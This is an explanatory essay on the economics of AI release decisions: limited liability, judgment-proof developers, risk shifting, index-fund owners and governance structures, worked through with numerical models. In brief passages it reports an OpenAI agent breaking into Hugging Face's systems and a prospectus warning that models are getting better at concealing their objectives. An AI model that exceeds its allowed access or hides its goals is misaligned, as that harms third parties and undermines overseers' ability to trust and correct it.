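# Investor and board incentives when an AI release could cause more harm than the company is worth

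## The release decision, the people who make it and the losses they can bear

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. The *release decision* is the developer's choice whether to sell the model, delay it, restrict it to selected customers or keep it in-house. A release brings in revenue but can also do harm, for instance if someone uses the model to design a pathogen or attack a power grid, or if the model acts in ways its developer did not intend and cannot stop. The company can pay for such harm only until its money runs out, and the law shields its shareholders from paying the rest. Lawyers and economists know this gap well from banks, chemical plants and nuclear operators. Two of the leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, adopted unusual corporate structures partly because they worried about it. According to *The Promise and Perils of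 Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024), they reasoned that a company seeking only profit will make unsafe choices whenever those bring in more money.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that no specific incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic's shares had begun trading on the stock exchange only eleven days earlier, so outside investors would now bear part of any lost revenue.

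### Shares, limited liability and creditors

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It normally carries a vote in the election of directors and a claim on whatever remains after the company has paid its creditors. These are the banks, bondholders, suppliers and staff to whom it owes fixed sums. When a company fails, creditors are paid first, and there is usually nothing left for shareholders.

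*Limited liability* means that shareholders can lose only what they invested. If the company's debts exceed its assets, creditors cannot pursue the shareholders' other assets. Courts rarely set the rule aside, and when they do it is mostly because an owner has used the company as a shell for fraud. The rule is useful because it lets strangers buy small stakes without closely monitoring the managers or one another's wealth. Without it, a venture that needs a hundred billion dollars could hardly raise the money from the public.

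People whom the company injures also become its creditors once a court awards them damages. A bank studies the borrower, charges interest to match the risk, takes collateral and writes limits into the loan, but someone who falls ill in an epidemic never agreed to the risk and had no chance to set terms.

Suppose a company has assets of $10 billion and owes lenders $4 billion, so its shares are worth $6 billion. Its product causes $30 billion of harm, a court holds it liable for all of it, and it has no insurance. The company now owes $34 billion but has only $10 billion. If all creditors rank equally, each receives about 29 cents on the dollar, which gives the victims $8.8 billion and the lenders $1.2 billion. The $21.2 billion that the victims don't recover is the *uncovered harm*, the part that exceeds what the company and its insurers can pay. (Lenders with collateral would take their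 $4 billion first and leave the victims $6 billion.) The shareholders lose their $6 billion, and would lose the same amount if the harm were $300 billion.

Lawyers call a company in this position *judgment-proof*, meaning unable to pay all the damages it is liable for. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, applies the term to AI developers and concludes that victims would not be fully compensated and that the company has no financial reason to guard against harm beyond what it can pay for.

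### How large the gap could be

*Firm value* is what the owners would lose if the company became worthless. For a listed company, that is roughly its market value. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). By 3 December the price had passed $122 and the company was worth nearly $2.2 trillion (ABC Bourse, 2026, *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%*). SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June at $1.77 trillion. OpenAI reportedly raised funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

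Friedman compares the companies' valuations with the losses from two past disasters. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage. One estimate says the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone $16 trillion, and an AI system might help someone deploy a worse virus. At its listing price, Anthropic was worth twelve times the damage from Katrina, but less than a tenth of the pandemic's cost to the United States. At the valuations above, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX together would cover about 28% of that cost.

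Even these ratios overstate the companies' ability to cover losses. Market value is the market's estimate of future profits, and much of it would vanish on the day the company's model caused a disaster. Cash is a more reliable measure. Anthropic (2026) raised about $91.6 billion, before fees, from its public offering, which was the largest share offering on record but brought in slightly less than the damage from one hurricane. It raised another $26 billion from a private sale of shares to seven business partners.

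Anthropic's prospectus warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company's insurance did not fully cover even a far smaller loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

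Nobody knows how likely the worst cases are. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median answer gave a 5% chance that AI causes an extinction-level event, and Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%. These are judgments that can't be based on past cases, and they concern AI as a whole over many years, so they are not the odds for a single release. They do show that the people in charge don't regard catastrophe as a fantasy.

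### Who decides

The chief executive normally decides when to release a model and answers to the board for the result. Founders tend to hold most of their wealth in company shares. Oreskovic noted that Anthropic's listing made billionaires of many employees and early investors, above all the seven cofounders. A successful release adds to such wealth, and a disaster can wipe it out, along with the executive's job and reputation. But the executive's financial loss is still limited to that wealth.

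An internal safety group tests the model and reports on its dangers. Its members can recommend delay, but their influence depends on whether the executive listens. They are employees who often own shares, so a release they oppose may well make them richer. They may lose their standing or their jobs if they object too often, but they lose their professional reputation if they don't object to a model that goes on to do serious damage. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also begun to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's.

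The board of directors has formal authority over the company and can dismiss the chief executive. Directors receive fees and often shares, and they risk lawsuits, damage to their reputations and the loss of their seats. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft promptly hired Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, and much of the research staff looked ready to follow. Within a week Altman was back, as McDonnell and Rozenshtein recount, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him eventually left, including the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The board had a duty to a nonprofit mission, and no shareholders could elect or remove it. It had the legal power to fire Altman but could not sustain the decision against people who were able to take the company's value elsewhere.

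Directors answer to whoever holds enough votes to choose them. At an ordinary company this *controlling shareholder* also owns a large stake and has the most to gain from a rise in the share price. But voting power can be held separately from a financial stake. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that elects most of the directors and a founders' company that casts 50.1% of the votes on other matters. Both vote through shares with no claim on profits. The founders also hold ordinary economic stakes, while the trustees are supposed to have none.

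The main developers take these legal forms:

- OpenAI is a *public benefit corporation* (a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those affected and a stated public benefit) under the control of a nonprofit, whose holding EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports.
- Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, listed, with the trust just described electing most of its board.
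- Google is a subsidiary of Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation.
- Meta is an ordinary listed corporation.
- xAI is part of SpaceX, an ordinary listed corporation.

Almost all of Anthropic's value to its shareholders depends on AI models. Alphabet's and Meta's shareholders also own large search, advertising and social media businesses, and SpaceX's shareholders also own a rocket business. A court could take those assets to pay damages if the company that owns them were liable, so these shareholders have more to lose from a disaster, though still less than $16 trillion.

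### The argument

Put together, the pieces form an argument with four premises.

1. The worst harm from a release exceeds firm value.
2. The owners do not bear the excess.
3. The people who decide on the release act for the owners.
4. Nothing else makes them heed the excess.

So they will accept more risk than society would.

Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion is considering a release that would add $100 billion to its value if all goes well, but has a 1% chance of causing a $16 trillion catastrophe in which the owners lose everything. The expected value for the owners is 99% of $100 billion minus 1% of $1.5 trillion, or plus $84 billion. If the whole harm is counted, the expected value is $99 billion minus $160 billion, or minus $61 billion. The owners would go ahead at any chance of catastrophe below about 6%, even though the release is worthwhile for society only if the chance is below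 about 0.6%.

The sum leaves out some of the release's benefits. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that AI has large side effects, both good and bad, and that a developer cannot charge for all the good ones. If users gain a further $100 billion that the company doesn't receive, society's sum turns positive, at $38 billion, and the release is the right decision, although the owners still value it more than society does. If users gain more than about $150 billion, the owners value the release less than society does. The argument therefore applies to releases where the chance of a very large harm outweighs the benefits the company can't capture, and it doesn't show that developers are reckless with every product.

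The claim that owners do not bear harm beyond the company's worth is weakest for extinction, the worst outcome, because shareholders would die along with everyone else. Company law does not limit that loss. Shareholders may still accept a higher risk of extinction than other people would, because they collect the profits if things go well and most other people do not.

American corporate law tends to favour shareholders but leaves managers considerable discretion, and the trust at Anthropic and the nonprofit at OpenAI exist to change whom the decision-makers serve. Anthropic's prospectus, however, focuses on investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about the risks to everybody else, and wants a second prospectus for AI. Because a prospectus is written for buyers of shares, this focus is weak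 evidence of how the company makes decisions, but it fairly indicates whom the law obliges a company to warn.

The last premise is the broadest and the easiest to doubt, because conscience, regulators, insurers and concern for its reputation with customers and recruits might all restrain a developer. Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and that rivals copy its safety practices once job candidates tell them why they chose Anthropic. He is describing the company he runs, however, and he grants in the same essay that competition also drives a race to the bottom. Friedman puts more weight on that race. He argues that being first to market may bring customers, capital and even geopolitical power, so a developer that spends on safety when its rivals do not risks losing the lead to them. The pause of November 2026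 is some evidence for Amodei's side, since Anthropic's shares rose about 9% three days after the announcement and investors had not abandoned the company. But a short delay costs investors little, and the shares may have risen for other reasons.

The sections below test the premises one by one, and *What the evidence supports* returns to the conclusion.

| Premise | Sections that test it |
|---|---|
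| 1. The worst harm exceeds firm value | When the harm is larger than the company can pay |
| 2. Owners do not bear the excess | How a risky release looks to different investors; Evidence from other industries: what happens when owners bear more of the loss; Proposals to make owners bear the uncovered loss |
| 3. Those who decide act for the owners | What the law requires of directors; Public benefit corporations; Trusts, foundations and founder shares that control the board; Evidence from other industries: whether the form of ownership changes risk-taking |
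| 4. Nothing else makes them heed the excess | Capped profits; Insurance for directors and for the company |

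## When the harm is larger than the company can pay

In 2026 the policy analyst Dean Ball imagined someone using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was worth about $800 billion at the time, less than a sixth of that amount, so a lawsuit for the full sum would ruin it. Ball concluded that companies have "little incentive" to avoid such a catastrophe if avoiding it costs real money today. He worked on the US government's AI Action Plan and then joined OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he is hardly hostile to the industry. Baker (2026) quotes the passage in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* and disputes only the word "little", arguing that a company that could lose everything has a large incentive, though a smaller one than society needs.

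Both writers accept that the harm can exceed the firm's value and that the owners don't pay for the excess. They disagree about how much care the owners will take to protect their stake. Economists have a model for working that out.

### How much care the owners' stake buys

The model comes from Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A company spends an amount x on care, which means anything that makes an accident less likely. For an AI developer that could be testing, filters against misuse or weeks of delay. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as spending rises, but each further dollar helps less than the one before. If an accident happens, it does harm H. The total cost to society is the spending plus the expected harm:

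x + p(x)H

This sum is lowest at the point where one more dollar of care reduces the expected harm by exactly one dollar.

Suppose the company can lose at most A, which is less than H. Its own cost is x + p(x)A, and it stops spending once another dollar would save its owners less than a dollar.

This example uses Ball's $5 trillion as the harm and Anthropic's $1.5 trillion listing value as the most its owners can lose. In billions of dollars, H = 5,000 and A = 1,500. If the company spends x billion on care, the probability of harm is p(x) = 0.01·e^(−x/2), so the risk is 1% with no care and halves with every $1.4 billion spent. (The curve is invented, since nobody has measured a real one.) An extra billion reduces society's expected harm by 25·e^(−x/2) billion, which equals 1 billion when x = 2 ln 25, or about 6.4. It reduces the company's expected loss by 7.5·e^(−x/2) billion, which equals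 1 billion when x = 2 ln 7.5, or about 4.0.

So society would spend $6.4 billion on care and leave a risk of 0.04%, while the company spends $4.0 billion and leaves a risk of 0.13%. The company's remaining risk is 3.3 times the best level for society, a ratio equal to H divided by A. At the point where the company stops, another dollar of care would reduce expected harm by $3.33. The total cost to society, including both care and expected harm, is $10.7 billion under the company's choice instead of $8.4 billion.

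The factor is exactly H/A only because the curve is exponential. On a curve where the returns to care diminish faster, such as one proportional to 1/(1+x), the remaining risk would be too high by a factor of only the square root of H/A, or about 1.8. On any curve, the company doesn't react to harm beyond its own worth. If the harm were as large as the pandemic's $16 trillion, society would want $8.8 billion spent on care, but the company would still spend $4.0 billion.

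On these numbers, Baker is closer to the truth than Ball, because fear of losing the company removes 87% of the original risk. Baker's own figures are less encouraging. If the $5 trillion event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, preventing it is worth $500 million to society. Baker estimates that claims of $400 billion would bankrupt a company valued at $800 billion, because much of its value is goodwill. Baker therefore puts the company's expected loss at $40 million. That is too low, because bankruptcy would cost the owners the whole $800 billion, whatever size of claim caused it. Their expected loss is $80 million, which is still 84% less than preventing the event is worth to society.

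Ball, however, attached the condition that care "entails real costs", and the result depends heavily on how large those costs are. Suppose care is ten times as expensive, so that halving the risk costs $14 billion. Society would still spend $18 billion and cut the risk from 1% to 0.4%. The company worth $1.5 trillion would spend nothing, because the first $1 billion would save its owners only $750 million. Testing and filters may be cheap in this sense, but delay is not. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A delay that cost it 25% of that revenue would use up the $4.0 billion that the company in the first example was willing to spend. The threat of ruin probably leads companies to take a good deal of cheap care but much less of the expensive kind.

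### Strict liability and negligence

The calculation so far assumes *strict liability*, under which a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under a *negligence* rule, it pays only if it took less than due care. In Shavell's model, the courts know what level of care is best for society and set due care at that level.

The company can then spend $6.4 billion on full care and owe nothing, or spend less and risk losing its entire value. If it is worth $1.5 trillion, its cheapest negligent option costs $6.0 billion ($4.0 billion for care and $2.0 billion in expected losses), so it stays negligent. At $2.2 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value in early December, that option would cost $6.8 billion, and the company would do better to take full care. The company switches to full care at a value of $1.84 trillion, or 37% of the harm, according to a formula in Miceli and Segerson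 (2002), *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*.

| Company's worth ($ billions) | Care under strict liability ($ billions) | Remaining risk | Care under negligence ($ billions) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 or less | 0 | 1% | 0 | 1% |
| 800 | 2.8 | 0.25% | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 1,500 | 4.0 | 0.13% | 4.0 | 0.13% |
| 2,200 | 4.8 | 0.09% | 6.4 | 0.04% |
| 5,000 | 6.4 | 0.04% | 6.4 | 0.04% |

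A negligence rule gives the company a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because a company that takes due care isn't liable, whereas under strict liability care only makes it less likely that the company will have to pay. Under negligence, a company can therefore be worth much less than the harm and still take all the care society wants.

Yet several lawyers who write about AI want strict liability. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would apply the rule that American courts use for exceptionally dangerous activities. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier models to dynamite and pet tigers, whose owners pay for injuries even if they took reasonable precautions. Weil objects to negligence because courts examine only some of a defendant's choices. After a road accident, they consider whether the driver was speeding,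 texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth its risk to others. Similarly, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability if someone bypassed the safeguards and used the model for fraud, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. Weil adds that nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe, so the best current practice may not be good enough.

That objection challenges the assumption behind Shavell's result. Suppose a court accepts the industry's usual practice, which costs $3 billion, as due care. The company will spend $3 billion and no more, which leaves a risk of 0.22%. Under strict liability the same company would spend $4.0 billion and leave a risk of 0.13%. Negligence is the better rule only if courts demand more care than the company would take under strict liability, and for a new technology courts have little to judge by except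 what developers already do.

The rules also affect the release decision differently. Under negligence, a company that takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. In the example, it therefore releases any model worth more than $6.4 billion to it, although the release costs society $8.4 billion in care and expected harm. Strict liability corrects this for a company that can pay in full, but not for the company worth $1.5 trillion, which releases any model worth more than $6.0 billion to it. Because this company takes less care, its release costs society $10.7 billion.

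### What owners lose and what victims can collect

In the model, A is the company's market value, because that is what the owners would lose. But victims' compensation depends on what a court can collect, which is far less.

Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, according to Mowshowitz. Its share sales in November brought that to at most about $250 billion, enough to cover 5% of a $5 trillion harm. The victims might get less, because Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, and suppliers could claim for broken contracts alongside the victims. A bankruptcy court could sell the company's models and equipment or give the victims the whole business, but few buyers would pay much for a product that had just caused a disaster.

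A rise in the share price increases what the owners could lose but doesn't add to the company's cash, which comes only from profits and selling new shares. *Tokenmaxxing*, in the newsletter no01, reports that investors put $65 billion into Anthropic at a valuation of $965 billion earlier in 2026. By early December the owners' possible loss had grown by about $1.2 trillion, but the November share sales had brought in only about $118 billion. In the example, under strict liability, the higher valuation cuts the remaining risk from 0.21% to 0.09%. Victims could have collected less than three cents on the dollar from the October cash and could now collect about five.

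Arguments about release decisions should therefore use market value, while cash matters for who pays afterwards. By market value, the first premise has weakened over the year, because a harm of $5 trillion was about six times Anthropic's worth when Ball wrote and is now a little over twice its worth. But investors pay more for Anthropic partly because they expect its models to do more, and a more capable model can probably do more damage. If H grows as fast as A, the company takes more care, but the remaining risk stays too high by the same factor.

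### Precautions that limit the damage

Some precautions make an accident smaller rather than prevent it. For example, a developer could release a model to a few thousand vetted customers first, or keep the means to shut off every copy within minutes. *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) shows that limited assets affect these precautions differently from those that prevent accidents. The company will either take the right amount of care, and so stay able to pay, or take none, because it gains nothing from a precaution if an accident would bankrupt it anyway.

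Suppose the chance of an accident is fixed at 1%, and $5 billion of containment would cut the harm from $5 trillion to $1.2 trillion. Society would save $38 billion in expected harm, far more than the containment costs. The owners of the company worth $1.5 trillion face an expected loss of $15 billion if they do nothing. With containment, they would pay $5 billion and expect to lose another $12 billion, for a total of $17 billion. They decline, even though the company could have paid for the smaller disaster in full. They would accept only if the company were worth more than $1.7 trillion.

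A company that declines containment may even spend too much on prevention. In this example, an uncontained accident costs the owners $1.5 trillion and a contained one would cost them $1.2 trillion, so declining containment gives them more reason to prevent accidents. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest expect less clear-cut results in practice, since no company fully controls the size of a harm. Still, their analysis suggests that outsiders should worry more about measures that limit harm after an accident than about measures that prevent one.

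The limit on what a company can pay can also push it towards more care. Money spent on care is money that victims can no longer collect, so in effect they subsidize it. T. Randolph Beard showed in 1990 that this can lead a company to take more care than is efficient. Miceli and Segerson express the subsidy as the probability of an accident times each dollar spent. At a risk of 0.13%, that is about a tenth of a cent per dollar, so the subsidy matters for frequent accidents but hardly at all for rare catastrophes.

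Fear of ruin could matter much more. The owners in the example are risk-neutral, but Shavell notes that a risk-averse injurer with just enough assets to pay would presumably take more than the efficient level of care. A founder whose whole fortune is in one company may weigh its loss far more heavily than its dollar value. If the people deciding weighed the loss at 3.3 times its dollar value, the company in the example would take as much care as is best for society. That weighting is quite possible for a founder, but much less likely for a pension fund that holds the shares among thousands of others.

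### Putting assets out of reach

Owners can also reduce A on purpose. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005) begins with the example of New York, where accidents involving taxis and hired cars rose by 41% in the 1990s. A taxi medallion, the licence to operate a cab, was worth about $275,000, but many owners had borrowed so heavily against theirs that little was left to pay anyone they injured. Owners of large fleets also split them into companies with two or three medallions each. A jury awarded $3.2 million to one man who was left permanently disabled, but he settled for $132,000.

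Che and Spier describe an entrepreneur who borrows $300 to buy a medallion, expects to earn $200 with it, and has a one-in-ten chance of causing $1,000 of harm. If the lender has first claim on the medallion, it will lend without interest, and after an accident the victims get only the $200 in earnings. If the victims have first claim, they get both the medallion and the earnings, worth $500, and the lender asks for $333 back to make up for the risk. Putting the lender first leaves the entrepreneur $30 better off on average and the victims $30 worse off.

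The cheaper loan also gives the entrepreneur more reason to be careful, because it leaves more to lose. If nothing goes wrong, the entrepreneur keeps $200 after repaying $300, but only $167 after repaying $333. The danger, according to Che and Spier, is that owners will borrow more than they need, so that lenders' claims absorb whatever the victims might have collected, and then take the cash out through dividends, share buybacks or high salaries. They have to take it out because victims can collect any borrowed money that remains in the company.

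Anthropic's finances don't fit that pattern. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it, and he expects it to pay no dividends. But a company can have few assets for victims to seize even if it never planned things that way. To the extent that the $800 billion of computing commitments are rental contracts, the data centres belong to suppliers, and a court could not sell them to pay the developer's victims.

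### Harms for which nobody pays

A company worth more than the harm would still take too little care if it expected to escape liability. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest distinguish this case from inability to pay. If the owners expect to be held liable only half the time, and to lose nothing otherwise, they take only half the loss into account. For the company worth $1.5 trillion, the remaining risk then doubles to 0.27%. Courts could correct for this by doubling the damages if the company is solvent, but that wouldn't work for a company that can't pay the original damages.

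A company could escape liability, if only because victims have to find out who harmed them. In July 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI didn't realise for nearly a week that it was responsible, Porcaro writes, and by then Hugging Face had gone to the FBI. The agent took little of value, and Hugging Face did learn who was responsible. But someone who used a model to attack a power grid would presumably try to hide which model it was.

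Even a successful claim can end in a payment far below the maximum. Fortune's *A copyright lawsuit over pirated books could result in business ending damages* (2025) reported an estimate that Anthropic, which then had annual revenue of $4 billion, might owe up to $1.05 trillion if a jury found that it had deliberately pirated six million books. The company settled for $1.5 billion, one seven-hundredth of that maximum. The maximum was never the likely result, and owners weighing a legal risk consider the probable payment rather than the largest possible one.

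Some harms would lead to no payment at all. Nobody could sue over human extinction, as Weil points out, and a lesser catastrophe might still leave no working courts. Lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* (2026) doubted that anyone could sue beforehand to prevent such a disaster. Weil wants courts to impose extra damages after near misses, but this helps only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Ramakrishnan (2026) calls liability after the fact inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, and wants regulators or neutral experts to check developers' work in advance.

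Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, describes a growing tendency on the technolibertarian right to support liability for AI companies and to treat it as a reason not to regulate them. Marcus also supports liability but rejects it as a reason not to regulate. Shavell's model gives grounds for this position, because the threat of damages gives a company no added incentive to prevent the part of a harm that exceeds what it can lose.

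Liability can also fail without a catastrophe. If one developer publishes details that help its rivals catch up, and a rival then rushes out a dangerous model, the victims could not plausibly sue the developer that published the details. If AI systems spread misinformation or interfere in an election, Weil argues, nobody would have the right to sue for damages. The owners of the company responsible might lose nothing, and a higher share price would give them no further reason to take care.

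## How a risky release looks to different investors

In Shavell's model, a company chooses only how carefully to carry out an activity it has already decided on. An AI developer also chooses how dangerous a system to release. It could take every precaution a court might require and still release a system whose remaining risk is worth taking only for the developer's owners. Economists call this *risk shifting*, which means choosing a gamble whose gains go to the owners while others bear part of the losses. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gives the classic account, which deals with companies that borrow.

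### Why a share resembles an option

Jensen and Meckling ask why nobody lends $100 million to a company whose owner has invested only $10,000. Such an owner would look for projects with a huge payoff but little chance of success, keep most of the gain if one worked, and leave the lenders with most of the loss if it didn't. They compare this to playing poker with borrowed money when you can lose only a little of your own.

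Suppose a company owes lenders $500 billion and can choose between two projects. The safe one leaves it with $600 billion for certain, so the lenders get $500 billion and the owners get $100 billion. The risky one leaves it with either $1,100 billion or $100 billion, with equal chances, which also averages $600 billion. If it succeeds, the owners keep $600 billion after repaying the debt. If it fails, the lenders take the remaining $100 billion and the owners get nothing. On average, the owners receive $300 billion from the risky project, three times what they get from the safe one, while the lenders receive $300 billion instead of $500 billion.

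The owners would choose the risky project even if it were worth less on average than the safe one. If success left the company with only $900 billion, the risky project would average $500 billion, $100 billion less than the safe one. The owners would still average $200 billion, twice what they would get from the safe project.

A call option is a right, but not an obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. Jensen and Meckling describe shareholders as having an option to buy the company back from its lenders for the amount of the debt. If the company is worth more than the debt, they pay and keep the difference, and if it is worth less, they walk away. Larger swings in value make an option worth more, because the holder gains from a big rise but loses no more from a big fall than from a small one. Damages work much like the debt, except that the company owes them only after a disaster.

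Lenders who expect the owners to pick the risky project lend less against the same promise of repayment, so the owners bear the expected loss. People who might fall ill in an epidemic can't protect themselves this way. Jensen and Meckling also note that Eugene Fama and Merton Miller had judged the conflict between owners and lenders probably unimportant in practice, because a project that adds more to a company's value than it costs usually helps lenders too. Most AI releases are presumably like that, and the conflict arises over the few that carry a real chance of ruin.

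### The release as a gamble

Take a developer worth $1,000 billion with no debt. A release would add $100 billion to its value and give other people benefits worth $50 billion. With probability p, it instead causes harm of $10,000 billion, and the victims take the whole company as part payment. In billions of dollars, the owners break even when

(1 − p) × 100 = p × 1,000

which gives p = 100/1,100, or 9.1%. Society gains 150 if all goes well and loses 10,000 if it doesn't, so it breaks even when

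(1 − p) × 150 = p × 10,000

which gives p = 150/10,150, or 1.5%. At a risk of 5%, the release is worth $45 billion to the owners on average and costs society $358 billion.

If the company has borrowed half its value, the owners have only $500 billion to lose but still collect the whole gain:

(1 − p) × 100 = p × 500

They now accept a risk of up to 16.7%. The lenders could lose the other $500 billion and gain nothing from the release.

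The owners' limit depends on how large the gain is relative to the company's current value. For the same $100 billion gain, the owners of a company worth $2,200 billion, about Anthropic's value in early December, would accept at most a 4.3% risk. But if the gain grows in proportion to the company's value, as it may when more capable models earn more, the limit stays at 9.1%.

### Losing ground to a rival

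In those sums, a company that holds back keeps what it has. Suppose instead that the developer with no debt would lose $300 billion of its value to a rival. Holding back then leaves its owners with $700 billion, while a release leaves them with $1,100 billion or nothing:

(1 − p) × 1,100 = 700

The owners break even when the chance of catastrophe, p, is 400/1,100, or 36.4%. If the company has borrowed $500 billion, its shares are worth $200 billion if it holds back and $600 billion if the release succeeds. Its owners would then accept up to a 66.7% chance of catastrophe.

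Society's limit stays at 1.5% if the rival's product is safe, because the $300 billion only moves from one company to another. If the rival is about to release something equally dangerous, holding back may achieve less. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that one developer's caution does no good while its competitors rush ahead. That is true if a criminal could use either model for the same attack. But if the two models could fail in separate ways, each with a 2% chance of disaster, one company's restraint cuts the total risk from about 4% to 2%.

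Anthropic's prospectus shows how much competition matters to a developer. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless its models start improving themselves. A month later, it paused on its own. That is compatible with the prospectus because a pause of a few weeks costs far less than permanently losing 30% of the company.

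Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic also told investors an accident at any frontier developer could damage its business. If a rival's accident could wipe out the company whether or not it releases, that risk gives owners no added reason for caution. It reduces the value of releasing and the value of holding back in the same proportion, so the owners' limit remains 36.4%.

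### Owners who hold the whole market

Many large shareholders own a slice of almost every listed company. Suppose a fund holds 5% of the debt-free developer and 5% of the rest of the stock market, which is worth $60 trillion and would fall by a tenth in the disaster. If the release goes well, the fund gains $5 billion. If not, it loses $50 billion on the developer and $300 billion on everything else:

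(1 − p) × 5 = p × 350

The fund accepts a risk of at most 1.4%, slightly less than society does. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the stake, so it is the same for a saver with $1,000 in an index fund, which buys the whole market. The fund doesn't mind if the company falls behind a rival, provided it also owns 5% of the rival. If the rival is privately owned or foreign and the fund has no stake in it, the limit rises to 5.6%.

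Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, makes this argument about climate change. Diversified investors should want each company to stop damaging their other holdings, which Condon uses to explain why big funds have pressed fossil fuel producers to cut emissions. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend one another's work, such investors will accept losses at individual companies if that sufficiently reduces the damage elsewhere. *Systematic Stewardship* (2022), by Jeffrey Gordon, similarly argues that an index fund has already spread out the risks specific to each company, so its manager can do most for clients by reducing the risks that hit all companies at once.

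In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue that many shareholders care about harm to others, and that a company should follow their wishes when it can prevent the harm more cheaply than they could repair it. In the example, at a risk of 2%, someone with $1 million of the developer's shares would gain $78,000 on average from the release, and everyone else together would lose $53 billion. That shareholder would vote against the release if they valued a stranger's dollar at even two millionths of their own.

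The fund's limit is close to society's only because of the numbers chosen. A fund loses money when share prices fall, but a disaster can kill many people without destroying much stock market value. American share prices fell by about a third early in the coronavirus pandemic but ended 2020 higher than they started. If the disaster took only 1% off the market, the fund would accept a risk of 5.9%.

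Fund managers also have little reason to find out which releases are dangerous. Suppose the risk is 3% and the release therefore costs the fund's clients $5.65 billion on average. A manager who charges 0.05% of assets a year would earn $2.8 million more a year by stopping the release. If the attempt had only a 1% chance of succeeding, the average gain would be $28,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for an analyst. The clients of competing funds would also share the benefit without paying for the work.

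No one can say whether the risk is 1% or 3%, although the fund should support the release at 1% and oppose it at 3%. Even the developer may not know. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because the models have become better at concealing their objectives. A fund that pressed rival developers to hold back would also run into competition law, since scholars already worry that investors who own shares in rival companies discourage them from competing.

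### How these owners vote

Shareholders don't vote on releases, but they can submit proposals, most of them advisory, to the annual meeting. At Anthropic, other shareholders have little influence even over those votes because the founders' company has a majority of the votes. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes the prospectus as saying that buyers of the public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

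Votes at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are the best evidence of what outside shareholders want. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises funds on how to vote, counts at least ten AI proposals at the three companies, more than in any earlier year. Average support fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The most popular proposal, with 18.4%, asked Amazon how data centres would affect its emissions targets. The others covered topics such as training data, misinformation and water use, and Glass Lewis mentions none about catastrophic harm.

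The founders' votes explain only part of this. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin control more than half the votes, while BlackRock, the largest disclosed outside holder, has 2.5%. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates how everyone else voted by assuming the founders and other insiders backed the board on every item.

| Proposal at Alphabet, June 2026 | Official support | Estimated support without insiders' shares |
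|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Report on data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Report on oversight of user and cloud customer data | 6.0% | 18.5% |
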